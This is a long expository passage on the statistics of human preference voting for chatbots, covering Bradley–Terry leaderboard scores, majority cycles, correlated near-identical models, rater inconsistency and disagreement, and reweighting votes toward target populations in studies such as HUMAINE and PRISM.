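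The result for Arena is less alarming than it sounds, because someone has to pick the votes that matter most. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that up to 30 random changes barely moved the overall order. If two models are almost level, a tiny change can swap them, but readers can already see from the overlapping intervals that their order is uncertain. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also ran a stricter test on two neighbouring models, at a rank they chose separately for each data set. The lower-ranked model's whole interval had to end up above the higher-ranked model's. This took about 13 times as many altered votes on average as swapping the two scores.

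Publishing ranks based on intervals doesn't fully remove the problem. Huang and colleagues found cases in which a model was the only leader by that method but lost its position after they deleted a few votes. The intervals also assume that the votes are a fair sample, so they don't protect a leaderboard from dishonest voting. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred planted votes, among 1.7 million, were enough to change the top ranks considerably. Before announcing a new leader, it is sensible to check whether its position depends on a few votes, and to read those votes.

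### When no set of scores can fit

More votes make the scores more precise, but they don't make one number per model an adequate description of voters' preferences if it isn't one already. Suppose three voters each rank the models in a clear and consistent order.

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each model beats one rival by two votes to one and loses to the other, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though no individual voter's preferences do. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the 18th century.

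Each model wins three of its six votes, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split in every comparison, but the actual split is always two to one. Having three million voters divided equally among these three orders would make the scores extremely precise without making the predictions any more accurate.

According to Xing, one score per model can reproduce the vote shares if and only if the logarithms of the odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. In the cycle above, the odds are 2 to 1 at each of the three steps, so the total is 3 × ln 2 (about 2.08) instead of the required zero.

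A majority cycle is the most visible way to break this condition, but votes can also break it without a cycle. In the earlier example, A beat B by 70 to 30, B beat C by 60 to 40 and A beat C by 65 to 35. The majorities rank A first, B second and C third, but the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A add up to 0.63 instead of zero.

The fit can even reverse a clear majority. In an example adapted from Xing, with 100 votes on each pair, A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 88 to 12. A wins both of its comparisons, but B has more total wins, 128 to 120, because it beat C so heavily. When every pair has the same number of votes, Bradley–Terry ranks options by total wins. This gives the same order as the Borda count, which is an option's average vote share against all the others. The fit therefore puts B first and predicts that it will take 53% of the votes against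 A, although it actually took 40%.

There can be many such conflicts on a large leaderboard. With n models, the formula has n − 1 differences to adjust to describe n(n − 1)/2 pairs, as Fang and colleagues point out. For 129 models, that is 128 differences for 8,256 pairs.

Xing measured how badly the condition fails in practice, using the same 57,477 Arena votes as Huang and colleagues. After dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds between these pairs unexplained. A limited number of votes would leave some variation unexplained even if one score per model were exactly right, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes under that assumption. The unexplained share averaged 2.5% and reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of the simulations.

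This is good evidence that one score per model isn't exactly right, but the error is small. After a rough correction for chance, Xing estimates that the scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, compared with the one bit carried by a fair coin toss. No single loop of three models stood out. The result also depends partly on how ties are counted, because treating them as half wins raised the probability of such a mismatch by chance from 0.8% to 6%.

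Xing attributes the pattern to voters noticing some differences more easily than others. An obvious flaw produces a lopsided vote, while a serious but hidden one may leave the vote nearly even. Xing acknowledges that the same pattern can arise when a site pools votes from different people and prompts. The three voters above, for example, produce a cycle even though none of them overlooks anything. One response is to estimate separate scores for different groups of voters.

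### Near-identical models

Companies often want to know whether a new version of a model is better than the old one, but theory predicts that one score per model will fail for this comparison.

The economist Gérard Debreu made the argument in 1960 with recordings of music. Suppose there are two recordings of the same symphony, one played slightly better than the other, and a third recording of something quite different. Listeners prefer the better performance of the symphony by, say, 80 to 20. They split about evenly between either performance and the third recording, because that choice depends on what they feel like hearing. A single score for each recording can't fit all three results, because the even splits imply equal scores for the two performances, and so a 50–50 vote between them.

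Bakshi and colleagues looked for this pattern in 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before using any votes, they labelled each pair according to whether the models were versions of the same model, different sizes from the same generation, other models from the same laboratory, or unrelated. They then added a multiplier k to the Bradley–Terry formula:

ln(odds of i over j) = k × (sᵢ − sⱼ)

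For unrelated models, k is 1. A larger k means votes are more lopsided than the scores predict. The main analysis excluded ties and pairs with fewer than 50 decisive votes, leaving 1.14 million votes.

| Relation between the models | Pairs | Multiplier k, 2023–2024 votes | 95% interval | Multiplier k, 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.15 |
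| Same laboratory, different generation | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.17 |

In votes between two versions of a model, the log odds of winning were therefore 1.37 times what the scores predicted. This turns a predicted vote share of 55% into 57%, and one of 70% into 76%. Two sizes of Llama 3 show the same effect over 7,797 decisive votes. Their results against the same other models predicted that the larger would win 60.3% of these votes, but it won 64.7%.

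Thurstone's model of fluctuating impressions offers an explanation. If the impressions that two answers make have the same variance σ² and a correlation ρ, the difference between them has the variance

2σ²(1 − ρ)

Two versions of a model tend to have the same habits. A voter who wants a short answer today may like both of them less than usual if both are wordy. That change affects the two impressions equally and cancels out when the voter compares them. The higher the correlation, the less chance interferes with the comparison, and the more often the better version wins. Compared with an uncorrelated pair, the multiplier is

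k = 1 / √(1 − ρ)

A multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47. The correlation between versions must be higher if unrelated models are also correlated, which is likely because many are trained on similar data. The calculation is approximate because Thurstone's bell curve differs slightly from the Bradley–Terry curve.

The pattern held in most of Bakshi and colleagues' checks. Two of them tested whether launch timing explained it, because Arena often shows a new model against its predecessor in the weeks after launch, when the voters and prompts may be unusual. Giving each model a separate score for every week hardly changed the multipliers, and unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other showed no effect. The 2025 data contain far fewer votes. Taken together, they also don't fit the plain formula, but the interval for each kind of pair reaches or nearly reaches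 1.

The treatment of ties matters more. If "both are bad" counts as a tie, about 44% of votes between versions of the same model are ties, compared with 35% between unrelated models. Counting ties as half wins lowers the multiplier for versions from 1.37 to 1.19. People seem to find two versions equally good or bad more often than two unrelated models, but to agree more about which is better when they do see a difference.

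The wording of the answers also supports the explanation. In the 2025 data, pairs of models with similarly worded answers had more decisive votes, and whether the models were related made little further difference. In the 2024 data, family relations still mattered after Bakshi and colleagues controlled for similar wording and formatting. Similar wording is plausibly part of the cause, but probably not all of it.

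The effect could also have causes other than correlated impressions within a single vote. Two versions of a model may be good at the same prompts, or appeal to the same people, and pooling all the votes could then produce a similar pattern. Bakshi and colleagues divided the prompts into 20 topics and scored each model on each topic, and the effect remained. But topics are broad, and most Arena prompts have only one voter.

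They therefore used four language models as judges, which could be given the same prompt many times. The judges made 138,400 choices, each between two or three answers to one of 200 prompts. If an unrelated third answer is replaced with a near-copy of one of the other two, the near-copy should take votes mainly from the answer it copies. When the researchers pooled the prompts, the odds of the judges choosing the other answer over the copied one rose by about 10%, as expected. Within individual prompts, the average rise was only about 3%, with an interval that included zero, although two of the four judges showed a clear effect. Differences between prompts may therefore explain part of the pattern for these judges, but it is unknown whether the same is true of human voters.

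### How much the error matters

This failure has little effect on the leaderboard. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected the 2023–2024 scores for family relations between models, scores changed by 2.2 points on average and by 8 at most. No model moved more than three places, and no two related models swapped order. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.9999, where 1 means the order is unchanged. The effect was small because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models.

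The correction improved predictions for votes not used in the fit, but it reduced the overall prediction error by only about 0.1%, mostly by predicting ties better. For related models, the plain scores put the log-odds about 9% too close to even, and the multipliers roughly halved this error. When the researchers applied multipliers from the 2024 data to the 2025 models, they could not establish that the multipliers improved predictions of winners.

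More elaborate formulas, with hundreds of extra numbers to fit, helped less than a few well-chosen facts about the models. Ameli and colleagues had already extended Thurstone's model so that the impressions of any two chatbots could be correlated, and used the results to sort chatbots into tiers. Their formula can represent near-identical models, but the similarity has to be estimated from the votes alone. In Bakshi and colleagues' tests, it barely improved on plain Bradley–Terry scores overall and did worse on pairs missing from the data used to fit it. An approach based on Xing's, with a separate multiplier for every pair, had the same weakness.

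The findings on near-identical models also show that limited attention, Xing's explanation, doesn't account for all of the misfit. If similar models are hard to tell apart, inattention should make the votes between them less decisive, but among people who see a difference, the votes are more decisive. Voters may still overlook hidden flaws in other comparisons.

One score per model is therefore a reasonable way to order many unrelated models, as long as readers ignore differences smaller than the uncertainty. But it gives a poor estimate of how much better a new version is than the old one, which needs votes between the two. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct decisive votes gave the new version's vote share to within about 3 percentage points. Votes against other models left an error of 2.5 points, however many there were. By ordinary sampling arithmetic, direct votes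 become more accurate at around 400, which a busy site could collect quickly by showing voters that pair.

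## What a split vote can mean

Suppose 100 people compare two answers, and 60 choose A while 40 choose B. Each person may be unsure and choose A about 60% of the time. Or 60 people may always choose A and 40 may always choose B. The votes would look the same in both cases, so polling another 100 people would not show which is true.

Asking the same people again would show whether they are unsure or form two firm camps. An unsure voter who chooses A with probability 0.6 chooses A twice with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and B twice with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so about 52% of unsure voters would give the same answer both times, compared with 100% of voters in two firm camps.

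If the ballot has no tie button, the split could also come from 20 people who always choose A and 80 who have no preference and divide evenly.

| Who is voting | Vote without a tie button | Same answer when asked twice | Vote with a tie button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 unsure people who each choose A 60% of the time | 60 to 40 | 52% | 60 to 40 |
| 60 people who always choose A, 40 who always choose B | 60 to 40 | 100% | 60 to 40 |
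| 20 people who always choose A, 80 with no preference | 60 to 40 | 60% | 20 to 0, with 80 ties |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no number of anonymous forced choices can separate these explanations. In a large population that splits 60–40, two people picked at random disagree 48% of the time, whichever explanation is right. Subtracting how often people disagree with themselves leaves the disagreement due to stable differences between people, which is 0 percentage points for the unsure voters, 48 for the firm camps and 8 when most people are indifferent.

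Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on simulated votes. Their proof assumes that a person's two votes are independent, but real voters may remember their first choice and repeat it, which would make their preferences look firmer than they are. A careless voter who always clicks on the left-hand answer also looks consistent, unless the evaluator swaps the answers' positions the second time.

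### How often people repeat their choices

Few evaluations ask the same person to judge the same pair twice, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge 75 pairs of chatbot answers, then judge them again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. This rose to 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and fell to 59% when they had called it "slightly better", though with so few judgements the gap could be due to chance. Ignoring ties, 68% is the rate we would expect if people picked their usual favourite 80% of the time. A single vote is therefore useful evidence of what someone prefers, but far from conclusive.

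Ratings can vary even more. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined PRISM, a data set in which people rated chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs of identical or very similar exchanges where the same person had rated both.

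Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 of these cases, in which the exchange was identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, a survey-research term for answers people give when they have no real opinion, and 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One person, for example, gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. But all 44 cases were inconsistent, so these counts don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

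In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between chatbot answers and explain their choices. In 200 cases, the page that asked for an explanation secretly swapped in the answer they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and many defended the answer they had turned down. This suggests that many had no strong attachment to their choice, and that a voter's explanation is weak evidence of why they voted as they did. It doesn't prove that the original choices were random, since participants saw only one answer when explaining and had to remember the other.

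Someone who gives a different answer months later may have really changed their mind. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one person rated a set of images again after six months. Agreement between the two rounds, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The paper attributes the differences to the rater becoming more sensitive to errors in how the images represented people, much as Arena's voters became harsher over time. To separate such changes from momentary inconsistency, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) repeated six choices between kidney patients twice within each of five sessions. Different answers within one session probably don't reflect a change in values, but answers that change between sessions and then stay the same may reflect one.

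### Six sources of disagreement

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to explain why people disagree about chatbot answers. It uses two data sets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. For each of about 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, three to five people rated both answers from 1 to 5. After setting aside pairs on which judges had only slight preferences or called ties, Zhang and colleagues found opposing preferences on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

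Three of the researchers then read 50 of these split pairs from each set and noted the likely causes. A pair could have several. The table lists six general sources of disagreement alongside the researchers' figures and how one would expect the same person to vote a second time.

| Source | Example | Share of split pairs (MultiPref / HelpSteer2) | Expected second vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | A voter clicks without reading | Not measured | Often different |
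| Near-equal outputs | Two recipes differ only in a few words | Not measured | Often different, or a tie |
| Ambiguous prompt | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one model describes itself and the other acts the part | 20% / 22% | Same, if the voter reads the prompt the same way |
| Different weights on attributes | One answer about a necklace has 53 words and the other 356 | Length 38% / 44%, format 20% / 32%, taste 14% / 22% | Usually the same |
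| Different values | One answer refuses to discuss physically disciplining a pet, and the other suggests ways to do it | 16% / 0% | Usually the same |
| Factual error by some judges | A voter believes a false date | Errors of any kind in the answers 14% / 24% | Same, until the voter learns the truth |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than mistakes by the judges. Their method can't fully establish this, because they inferred the causes from the answers. If a judge picked at random between a 53-word answer and a 356-word one, the choice would look like a preference about length. Strong preferences are better evidence, and judges had opposing strong preferences on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. But the ten people who judged the same pairs twice kept their strong preferences only about three-quarters of the time.

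Each source of a split vote needs its own test. To test for inattention, a researcher can look at what voters read before they choose. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) does this by tracking mouse movements over the prompt and the two answers.

For ambiguous prompts, *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) proposes giving judges extra context, written as follow-up questions and answers. Someone who asks for a good laptop might add that they are a student who travels a lot. If the split disappears with this context, the judges had probably been imagining different users, and if it remains, they disagree about something else.

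There is good evidence that people are less consistent when outputs are hard to tell apart. *Compare without Despair* (2024) found that individual raters were more consistent when two models' outputs were easier to distinguish. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) found that judges of images agreed less when the two image models were of similar quality. But Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found no such pattern in MultiPref. The experts' majority verdict differed from the crowdworkers' on about half the pairs, whether the two models were close in overall quality or far apart. One possible reason is that a model's overall quality is a poor guide to its individual answers. A strong model sometimes gives a weak answer, and two equally good models can give very different ones.

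Judges who weigh qualities differently or hold different values are hardest to tell apart from judges who read the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one judge may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each would vote the same way if asked again. Clearer instructions might remove the disagreement if the evaluator wanted to know which answer was more informative, but if the evaluator wanted to know which answer people prefer, the disagreement is part of the result.

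More detailed instructions can raise agreement without showing why people had disagreed. In *DMoERM* (2024), annotators agreed more often about which of two texts was better when they first scored each one on five qualities, including readability and logic. They may have read more carefully, or the list may have led them to apply the same standards.

### How much judges agree

Studies of agreement usually compare different people's judgements of the same item. They report several versions of kappa, so the figures below are only roughly comparable.

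| Task | Judges per item | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing chatbot answers (MultiPref) | 4 | 0.27 |
| Rating chatbot answers (HelpSteer2) | 3 to 5 | 0.39 |
| Judging turns in a conversation | 5 | 0.33 |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Comparing items under a detailed protocol | 3 | 0.71 |

The conversation figure comes from *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), where all five judges agreed on only about a quarter of the items. The highest figure comes from *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), where three judges gave the same label to 70 of 100 items. That paper argues that its comparisons have objective answers, which would explain the high agreement.

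Agreement can be low on tasks that seem to have right answers, as well as on questions of taste. For example, agreement on the sentence task in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) was about as low as for chatbot answers. The four judges also used the labels differently. One chose "neutral" more often than the others, and another most often decided that the sentences contradicted each other.

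A split vote may reflect people's inconsistency more than stable differences between them. In *Search Arena* (2025), three experts agreed with users' votes on AI search answers 68% of the time, excluding ties. The ten people in the three-day study agreed with their own earlier choices at the same rate. The studies differ in their tasks and in how they count ties, so the match is partly a coincidence. But if people disagree with themselves about as often as they disagree with others, little of the disagreement comes from stable differences.

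Jha's study of MultiPref raises the same problem. Two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair, and the two experts disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. On 2,885 pairs, the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, but the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these. The groups may have different standards, but inconsistent voting could produce a similar result. Suppose all four judges have the same 80% chance of choosing the better answer. Both experts then choose the better answer with probability 0.64 and the worse one with probability 0.04, as do both crowdworkers. When each group agrees internally, the two groups would choose opposite winners about 11% of the time. Repeated votes from the same judges would help to show which explanation is right.

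Other evidence does point to stable differences between people. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analysed how people evaluated one another's labels and found that some were consistently stricter than others, and that some consistently agreed or disagreed with particular people. Random mistakes would not produce these patterns. Some stable differences are between demographic groups, but people within a group also differ.

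### When averaging removes disagreement

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences as information worth keeping. It uses "noise" only for unwanted variation, such as that caused by inattention or unclear instructions. A common view, by contrast, is that disagreement is noise around a single true answer, so more votes will average it away.

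Averaging works fairly well when some votes are careless. Suppose 20% of voters click at random and the rest prefer A by 70 to 30. A then receives 66% of the vote and still wins, and with enough votes the random clicks are very unlikely to change that. However, collecting more votes of the same kind only makes the 66% estimate more precise. It doesn't move the estimate towards 70%, A's share among the careful voters.

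This depends on careless votes being evenly divided, and they aren't always. In PluriHarms, a data set of harm ratings on a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. It is unclear whether this improved the verdicts. People who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent, so removing inconsistent raters may also remove people who sincerely see less harm.

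Averaging also works for questions with a checkable answer, as long as each voter is more likely than not to be right. If each of three independent voters is right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) uses this formula to explain when a group does better than an individual. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority of three voters is right about 65% of the time, and the majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

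The argument fails when people want different things. If 60 people want a short answer about the necklace and 40 want a long one, a company that gives everyone the short answer will disappoint the same 40 people every time, however many votes it collects.

A stable average can hide disagreement between individuals. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split the votes at random into two halves and compared the average preferences in each. The reliability was as high as 0.975, where 1 is a perfect match. Like a narrow interval on a leaderboard, this doesn't show that individuals agree.

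Model rankings can also stay the same when people disagree a lot about individual answers. Jha ranked the six MultiPref models by the experts' judgements and then by the crowdworkers', and got the same order. This was partly because some of the models were far apart. Jha estimates that switching from one group to the other would change the order in 28% of cases with six evenly spaced models, but in 86% with ten models spread over the same range.

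### When voters prefer a wrong answer

Suppose 100 people ask a factual question and see two answers, a confident one that is wrong and a cautious one that is right. Seventy choose the wrong one. With p at 0.3, the formula gives a majority vote of three people only a 22% chance of being right, and a majority vote of 101 practically none. Asking people again wouldn't help, because most would make the same mistake. Their votes would look like a stable preference, although many would probably change them if they knew the facts.

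Voters probably miss factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of people to rate the overall quality of 900 texts from 1 to 5, and another group to mark ten kinds of error in them. The texts were mainly news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models. The paper estimates that, of the ten kinds of error, refusing to answer lowered the rating most, while factual errors and contradictions of the information in the prompt lowered it much less.

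The raters may have noticed the factual errors and not minded them, or they may have missed them. A second experiment supports the idea that they missed them. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more of them in authoritative answers. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. More assertive answers also tended to receive higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.68), though this doesn't show that the tone caused the higher ratings.

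These experiments used ratings of models from 2023, and the researchers who checked the answers were also testing the hypothesis. Newer studies show that the problem can occur in direct choices, but they are too small to show how often it does. One participant in Wu's study praised a swapped-in answer as "specific and accurate" even though it said Lucifer is a planet. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked the facts in 50 conversations. Only 12 of the responses made factual claims, and 9 of those contained an error. In two cases, the user chose the option with the most mistakes.

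Voting sites generally don't claim to measure accuracy. Compar:IA, a comparison site backed by the French government, describes its ranking as a measure of preference, according to *What Wins a Vote?* (2026). An evaluator who wants to know whether answers are true has to check them separately, against sources or with people who know the subject. In one of the 50 conversations, an expert on Italian comics kept testing the chatbot until it made something up. If that expert had voted alongside 99 people who had never read the comics, the expert's vote would have been the most informative but would have counted for only 1% of the result.

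## Whose preferences are counted

An evaluation's target population is the people whose preferences it claims to represent. The same votes can represent one population well and another badly. If 100 readers vote on answers to a question about comics and one of them is an expert, giving the expert 1% of the vote is fair when the aim is to find out which answer the readers prefer, but a mistake when the aim is to find out which answer is right.

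### Five possible target populations

A site can count the preferences of whoever votes. Arena's voters know what they wanted from their prompts, and a ranking presented only as what the site's visitors prefer needs no correction for who they are. The same ranking would be a poor guide for a health service choosing a chatbot for its patients, many of whom will never have visited such a site.

A company choosing a model for its own product has good reason to count the preferences of that product's users. It must also choose whether to count each person once or count each use, which gives heavy users more weight. A sample of current users is unsuitable for learning why other people don't use the product, because it excludes anyone who gave up on it.

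The general public's preferences matter when everyone pays for a system or has to rely on it, as with a government's advice service. But most people don't write software, so the public's average preference between two coding assistants is of little use to a team of programmers.

Experts are well suited to judge a draft contract or a treatment plan, because they can spot errors that other people miss. They may be poor judges of whether a leaflet makes sense to a patient. Experts also ask different questions, so a panel of doctors who write their own prompts would differ from the public in what they ask as well as in how they judge the answers. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied 583,043 prompts from a chat application run by Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Health workers wrote 11% of the prompts about health, but 24% of those about surgery and only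 2.5% of those about sleep and fatigue.

Some people are affected by outputs they never see. For example, a landlord might ask a chatbot to summarise a flat-hunter's references. The landlord may prefer a short, confident summary, while the flat-hunter would want an accurate one but doesn't get to rate it. An evaluator could recruit raters who have been in the flat-hunter's position. But it would be wrong to let affected people decide every case. When a tenant asks for help with a letter demanding repairs, the letter affects the landlord, who would probably prefer a weaker one.

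### Reweighting a skewed sample

Even after an evaluator has chosen a target population, the voters may not be representative of it. If 65% of younger voters and 40% of older voters prefer model A to model B, the overall winner depends on how many voters come from each age group.

| | A's vote share | Share of the sample | Share of the target population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people | 65% | 80% | 40% |
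| Older people | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| A's overall vote share | | 60% | 50% |

In the sample, A receives 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 40% = 60% of the vote. In the target population, it would receive 0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 40% = 50%. A leads in the sample only because young voters make up a larger share of it than of the target population.

This correction is called post-stratification. An evaluator multiplies A's vote share in each group by that group's share of the target population, then adds the results. In the example, each younger voter's vote counts as half a vote, and each older voter's vote counts as three.

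Relying heavily on a small group makes the result less precise. With 1,000 votes, the unweighted 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±3 points. The reweighted 50% depends mostly on 200 older voters, and its interval is about ±4.3 points. A sample with the right mix of ages could match that precision with about half as many votes.

A more serious problem is that the older people who vote may differ from those who don't. If only 30% of all older people prefer A, rather than the 40% in the sample, A's true share of the target population is 44%. Reweighting would still give 50%, and the evaluator couldn't detect the error from the votes. The evaluator also has to know each voter's age, which is difficult on a site with anonymous visitors.

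Reweighting changes the average but doesn't remove the disagreement between groups. A reader who sees only an average of 50% might conclude that people find models A and B equally good, although younger people lean clearly towards A and older people towards B.

### HUMAINE

Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants, applied post-stratification to chatbot votes in a leaderboard called HUMAINE. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* reports that 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. Prolific recruited them to fill 22 groups, or strata. Each country had three age bands and four ethnic groups, and the remaining groups were political affiliations, three in the United States and five in Britain. One person could belong to several groups, as a Black Labour supporter over 55 would.

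Participants chose their own topic and wrote at least three messages, with a median of six. Each message went to both models at once. A language model checked for one-word or copied messages, and Prolific removed anyone who received three warnings, which was less than 1.6% of the sample.

Participants then answered five questions, choosing one model or a tie each time. The first four were about how well each model did the task, how it communicated, how smoothly it adapted to the conversation, and how trustworthy and safe it was. The fifth was about which model was better overall. The first four questions came from a pilot study in which 514 people rated chatbots on 30 qualities. Many of those ratings rose and fell together, so Prolific reduced them to four groups.

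The ranking comes from a statistical model that estimated an overall score for each chatbot and an adjustment for each group of voters. Prolific then weighted the adjustments to match the two countries' populations. It did this separately for age, ethnicity and politics, so the weights don't cover combinations such as older Asian Conservatives. The paper describes the weights as census data, but neither country's census records which party people support, so the political weights must come from another source.

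Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Lower in the ranking, the intervals of many models overlapped. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55, and fell from second to tenth between the same age groups in Britain. Gemini did better with older participants.

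The models' ranking also depended on the question. Grok 3 ranked second for doing the task but eighth for communication. Magistral Medium ranked second for adapting to the conversation but twelfth for trust and safety. The paper lists Gemini as first for communication in one passage and a DeepSeek model in another. On trust and safety, 65% of the answers were ties, compared with 10% on the question about the overall winner. An ordinary conversation about cooking or sport probably gives people little reason to think one chatbot is safer than another.

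The rank shifts are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't compare them with the shifts that chance would produce. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons spread over 28 models, so a typical model appeared about 130 to 190 times per group. On Arena's 400-point scale, scores fitted to one group alone would have intervals of 50 to 60 points on either side. HUMAINE's statistical model reduces this uncertainty by also using votes from other groups, but some of the 2.8-place shift must still be noise. Chance should affect the age, political and ethnic groups about equally because they are similar in size. The finding that age moved ranks about twice as much as politics or ethnicity is therefore better evidence than the 2.8 figure itself.

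Participants chose their topics, so the age differences may also come from older people asking about different things rather than having different tastes. Reweighting by age can't separate these explanations. HUMAINE also can't show how consistent each person was, because its 119,890 answers to five questions make only about 24,000 comparisons, or roughly one per person.

Prolific found that the tie rates of some British groups differed by up to 8.5 points from the rates expected from their politics and ethnicity separately, but small samples could account for much of this. Black supporters of Reform UK, for example, made only 26 comparisons. With a tie rate near 10%, a sample of that size has a standard error of about 6 points.

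All three authors work for Prolific, which supplies research participants and so benefits if AI companies decide they need more representative samples. That doesn't make the results wrong, and other researchers can check the analysis because Prolific published the data. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. According to Prolific's *HUMAINE* page, the pool has since grown to include people from the Asia-Pacific region, the Middle East and North Africa, and Chinese expatriate communities, though expatriates are unlikely to be a good sample of people in China.

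### PRISM and Community Alignment

The people sampled and the answers they compare both affect whose preferences an evaluation can detect. Suppose raters compare two chatbot replies to a grieving person who asked for support. A religious rater might want a reply that mentions faith, but if both replies are secular, their vote can't show this.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how often a set of four model answers includes one that reflects particular values. They used two contrasts from research on values around the world. One is between traditional values, such as religion and family authority, and secular values. The other is between "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, and "self-expression" values, which stress individual freedom and tolerance. When they drew four answers from the same model in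 the usual way, on average only 15% of sets included an answer with traditional values, and 30% included one with survival values. When they asked a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" in one go, the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

PRISM, a data set from 2024, recorded the choices of 1,500 people in conversations about values and other topics. It was unusual at the time because it kept each person's choices separate and drew on a broad range of people, including a balanced sample of 473 from the United States and Britain. The first answers in these conversations came from 21 language models.

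Zhang and colleagues kept PRISM's prompts and answers but had a language model choose the most traditional answer each time. A small Llama model trained on these choices gave a more traditional answer than the original model in only 56% of comparisons. When the training used deliberately varied answers to the same prompts, the figure was 81%. A language model made the choices and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't measure human preferences. But it shows that even a diverse group of people can reveal little about some differences in values if they choose between similar answers.

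Similar answers aren't necessarily a fault in a leaderboard, because its purpose is to compare existing models. But voters who rarely disagree about those models may still want different things.

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 adults about which answers they want. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in samples designed to match each country's population. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as a wedding toast or travel advice, with four answers to each. Three answers were written to differ in values, with one at each extreme and one in between, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from a Llama model. The results looked similar in all five countries, but people within each country differed widely. On the paper's measure, English answers from 21 language models matched the values of only 41% of people.

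That figure excludes all cases where people chose the ordinary Llama answer, which usually leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Americans chose it 61% of the time, and Indians, who chose it least, 35%. With those choices included, preferences moved towards self-expression values, though many people in every country still leaned the other way. The figure therefore does not show that most people dislike what chatbots normally produce.

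The exclusion also leaves few usable choices per person. About 14 of each person's 20 requests concerned these two contrasts. If they were evenly divided, an American who chose the Llama answer at the average rate would have only about three usable choices for each contrast. With so few choices, scores would vary widely even if people chose at random. Part of the variation within countries is therefore probably chance, and the survey's averages are more reliable than its scores for individuals.

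Zhang and colleagues then built a larger data set, Community Alignment, from the same five countries. It contains 233,319 choices by 3,603 people, and 66% of the choices are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of answers, so researchers can study disagreement about a single request.

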